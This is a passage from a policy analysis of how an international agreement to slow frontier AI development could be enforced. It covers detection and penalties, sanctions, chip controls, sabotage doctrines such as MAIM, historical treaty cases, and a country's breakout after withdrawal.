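Some countries have more to bargain with. The Netherlands has no company at the AI frontier, but its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. Inspectors who want production records for chips would need both countries' cooperation, and both could reasonably ask for seats on the governing board in return.

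Taiwan is a harder case because its factories make most of the world's leading AI chips, but China would object to its joining as a country. In 1971 the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China, which ended Taiwan's membership. The agency's inspectors have continued to work in Taiwan under agreements that do not treat it as a member state. An AI body could use a similar arrangement to get the factories' records, though Taiwan would have no vote on the rules that govern its most important industry.

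## Dealing with violators and countries that stay out

A government that signs a slowdown agreement may gain by breaking it. In the first version of the two-country example, which leaves out the risk of catastrophe, a country that races while the other slows down scores 1 point more than it would by keeping its promise. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1 point. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10 points, which is more than three times the 3 points each side scores when both slow down.

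Penalties that large are hard to believe, because punishing a powerful country also hurts the countries that punish it. A government tempted to cheat will weigh the penalty by the chance that the others would impose it. Suppose cheating is detected half the time. If the others would punish 90% of detected violations, a penalty of 3 points means an average loss of 1.35 points for the cheater, which is enough to deter it. If they would punish only 5%, a penalty of 20 points means an average loss of 0.5, which is not enough.

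Catching violations early also lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. If inspectors stop a banned training run before it produces a useful model, the cheater gains nothing, so with a 50% chance of detection the penalty only needs to exceed 1. Penalties matter most for governments that see little danger. A government that sees a 20% chance of catastrophe may need none, as long as it trusts its rival, because it would gain less from racing alone than from both slowing down.

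### Responses short of force

The parties can respond to a suspected violation in several ways, listed here from mild to severe. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | Who can act | How fast | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Any party, or the international body | Hours to weeks | The suspect gets time to wipe its machines |
| Publicity | Any government or whistleblower | Days | A false accusation, or exposure of a source |
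| Loss of model access | Countries with frontier companies | Hours | Harmless users lose services |
| Loss of new chips | Chipmaking countries | Weeks to order, a year or more to hurt | The target builds its own |
| Trade measures | Countries with large markets | Months | Retaliation |
| Matched resumption | Other countries with frontier companies | Days to order, months to take effect | The race returns, perhaps over a false alarm |
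| Sabotage or force | A few military and cyber powers | Hours to strike, after long preparation | War |

An inquiry should establish whether a company or its government broke the rule. If a company hid a training run from its own government, that government can punish it. Belfield suggests that governments could refuse to let such a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which would probably hurt more than a fine. Other countries would need to act only if the home government did nothing within, say, 30 days. The suspect run would be suspended during that time.

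Publicizing a violation works best when outsiders can judge the evidence for themselves. In October 1962 American diplomats showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Evidence of a banned training run would more likely be a power reading or a computer log, which few people could interpret and a government could easily call a forgery.

Cutting off access to models is quick to do and easy to reverse, but it would have little effect on the United States or China, which have their own. Withholding new chips takes longer to hurt a country because its installed chips keep working for years. It would be a serious penalty for a country that imports all its chips and a smaller one for China.

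China also has reason to doubt threats of wider trade sanctions. It retaliated so effectively in the 2025 trade war that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

Matched resumption means that if one side cheats, the other goes back to racing. In the example, this cuts a cheater's score from 4 to 1, which deters cheating if the chance of detection is above one in three. The threat is believable because a country whose rival is racing scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But carrying out the threat ends the slowdown. The parties could limit the damage by matching only the violation, for example by allowing the other side one training run of the same size before the cap applies again.

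Resuming development after a rival breaks the agreement takes time. If it takes three months to discover the violation and four more to bring staff and chips back from other work, the violator gains seven months, about as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models. Companies could keep a team ready to restart, but a rival might take that as a sign that they plan to cheat.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

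The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, had weak detection and penalties. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, a founding member of the convention, had a veto.

In the early 1970s Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, and expanded their biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980 but could not prove them, and the Soviet Union faced no real penalty. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989, and President Boris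 Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

Former participants in the Soviet programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections could have corrected that belief and exposed the programme. A secret AI project could do damage much sooner, since a banned training run may take only months.

### Sabotage and force

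Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence by other means, but only after using a dispute-settlement process meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions".

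The draft also puts the burden of proof on chip owners. A data centre must keep its chips switched off for as long as inspectors cannot tell whether it is obeying the rules. The executive council could also disable chips remotely, if engineers develop a reliable way to do so. Inspectors would not have to prove a violation first, but a fault in the monitoring equipment could shut down a company that is obeying the rules.

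Members would promise to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues justify this by comparing the creation of one superintelligence to a large nuclear war. A non-member could therefore face sabotage for doing something it never agreed to give up. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

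In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that sabotage can deter states even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, a state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to stop it, because its success would threaten their security. Rivals could start by spying and secretly tampering with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them.

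Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes relations between the great powers. To make the situation more stable, they propose that governments explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

Their critics doubt that sabotage deters as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a rival's AI progress is hard to see, unlike a nuclear attack, and that sabotage might not delay it for long. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND are also sceptical of the nuclear comparison, because attacking a data centre to prevent a future danger is closer to a preventive strike than to retaliation, and the target country might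 have nuclear weapons of its own. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the theory needs clearer and earlier red lines, because a rival that waits for obvious signs of superintelligence may act too late.

The critics seem right about timing. With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days, which leaves very little time to notice it, judge its purpose and decide whether to risk a war. Once the developer has copied the finished model to other sites, destroying the data centre achieves little. Sabotage is more plausible against a project that needs one large, known site for months.

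Past attacks to stop weapons programmes give reason for caution. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a secret nuclear programme that international inspectors missed for years. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it was hiding banned weapons, but investigators later found no stockpiles. An AI agreement with a definite cap and working inspections would make an attack based on a mistaken belief less likely. Both sides would also know what might provoke an attack, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave largely to future understandings.

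### Drawing in countries outside

An agreement between the United States and China could hold for a while without other countries, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years.

Access to chips would be the main reason to join. Members could easily buy AI chips from one another, as long as inspectors monitored the chips, and would normally refuse to sell any to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, but members could withdraw both that and access to AI models.

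The safest benefits to offer are those that members can take back. If a model runs on members' own servers, they can end a country's access within minutes. Chips that have been delivered stay useful for a few years and chip factories for much longer, and nobody can recall published model weights. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about selling chipmaking equipment than chips because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

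A country that wants its own industry could reasonably see this as an offer of permanent dependence. The shared benefits in Belfield's proposal would be more persuasive if members promised them for several years and could withdraw them only after a proven violation. Otherwise a country could lose its AI services over a tariff dispute even though it had kept to the agreement.

### The Montreal Protocol

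The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals restricted trade with non-members and helped developing countries comply. Governments adopted it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Non-members that could show they met the protocol's limits on the chemicals were exempt. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid many of their costs. China joined that year, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. By September 2009 every UN member had joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered by the original controls.

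The members also dealt gently with a country that broke the rules. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Punishing a government that lacked the money to comply would have achieved less.

The Montreal Protocol is hard to copy for AI for two reasons. Companies found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals it controlled, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI has no comparable substitute. Trade limits are also harder to apply to AI, because customs officers can find a banned chemical in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether the refrigerator was designed with a banned AI model. The Protocol's members faced a similar problem, and in 1993 they decided that it was not feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.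 An AI agreement would do better to restrict chips, data centre equipment and access to models than to restrict everything AI has helped to produce.

### The US chip rule of November 2026

The US rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.

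VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The two figures are compatible because Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast. At the speeds in the earlier examples, 750 H100s would take over a year to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company could rent more chips by using several unconnected data centres.

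The rule gives Washington leverage over chips it has already let companies sell. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need new permission if it starts using its installed chips to serve Chinese companies. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

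The United States has also prepared ways to pressure other governments. It now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and could blacklist foreigners who take part in it. Members of an AI agreement could use similar measures against a country that sheltered banned training.

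The rule is less useful for getting China to accept a slowdown, because it offers nothing in return for one. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Those restrictions would still apply even if China opened every laboratory to inspectors. GZERO Media attributes the rule to public anger over alleged Chinese espionage involving Nvidia's former chief executive and over chip smuggling, which have little to do with making AI safe.

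Trump might still trade the controls away. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Chinese leaders. But his successors and Congress may not want to. The House of Representatives passed its own bill on remote access in January, and GZERO Media expects Congress to attach more chip controls to the annual defence bill. A president usually cannot promise to lift restrictions that Congress has written into law. In 1974 Congress limited trade with the Soviet Union because the Soviet government restricted emigration, and the law still applied to Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russians became free to leave.

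China also has leverage. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire in late November. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in some chips and electronics.

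These disputes already affect talks on AI. In October, the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue. Chinese negotiators will probably keep bringing up export controls in that dialogue, as they did in Geneva in 2024.

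An agreement could tie the controls to compliance. For example, Washington could license a fixed number of chips for monitored Chinese data centres after each successful inspection, and stop if inspectors found a violation. This would give China a reason to comply, though a weaker one as its own chip industry grew. The November rule also removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States could have used that control to limit access to models, though the government had never enforced the Biden-era rule that contained it.

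### North Korea's withdrawal

A country can also leave an agreement openly. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium records, it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of notice remained.

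The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and carried out five more tests by September 2017.

North Korea could move quickly because it already had the material. About 8,000 spent fuel rods had remained at its Yongbyon site under the agency's seals, and it extracted plutonium from them after the inspectors left. If the rods had been abroad, North Korea would have had to produce more fuel first or find another way to make a bomb.

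### How far a departing country could get

An AI power that left an agreement could move much faster. The table shows the shortest time in which different numbers of H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, at the speed in the earlier examples:

| Chips under the departing country's control | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 14 million (five large American companies, end of 2025) | 2 days |
| 1.16 million (Chinese companies, same estimates) | 25 days |
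| 348,000 (the Chinese total with 70% held abroad) | 83 days |
| 100,000 | 289 days |

The real times would be longer, because no country could connect all its chips for a single run. Even so, a large power could finish a banned run well before other countries agreed on sanctions. It would also keep the models it had already trained and whatever it had learned from inspecting its rivals.

A notice period helps only if the limits and inspections continue until it ends. If they stopped when a country gave notice, Chinese companies could in theory complete three such runs within three months. The draft treaty requires a country to give up its large groups of chips before it leaves, but a government that was leaving in order to race would probably refuse. The other members would then have the treaty's 12-month notice period to negotiate, stop that country's chip supplies and prepare to resume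 their own training.

Keeping chips abroad makes the notice period easier to enforce, because the host country can disconnect them. But countries would have to trust their hosts. Equal treatment would also be hard to arrange, because American companies would have to keep about 92% of their chips outside the United States to need at least 25 days as well.

Limits on chip production would also slow a departing country. The draft lets the executive council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI systems, and because they think monitoring can work.

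An agreement still needs to let members withdraw, since few governments would sign one that bound them while a rival cheated. Under the INF Treaty, a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An AI agreement could require a year's notice in ordinary cases and allow a much faster exit once independent inspectors had confirmed another member's serious violation.
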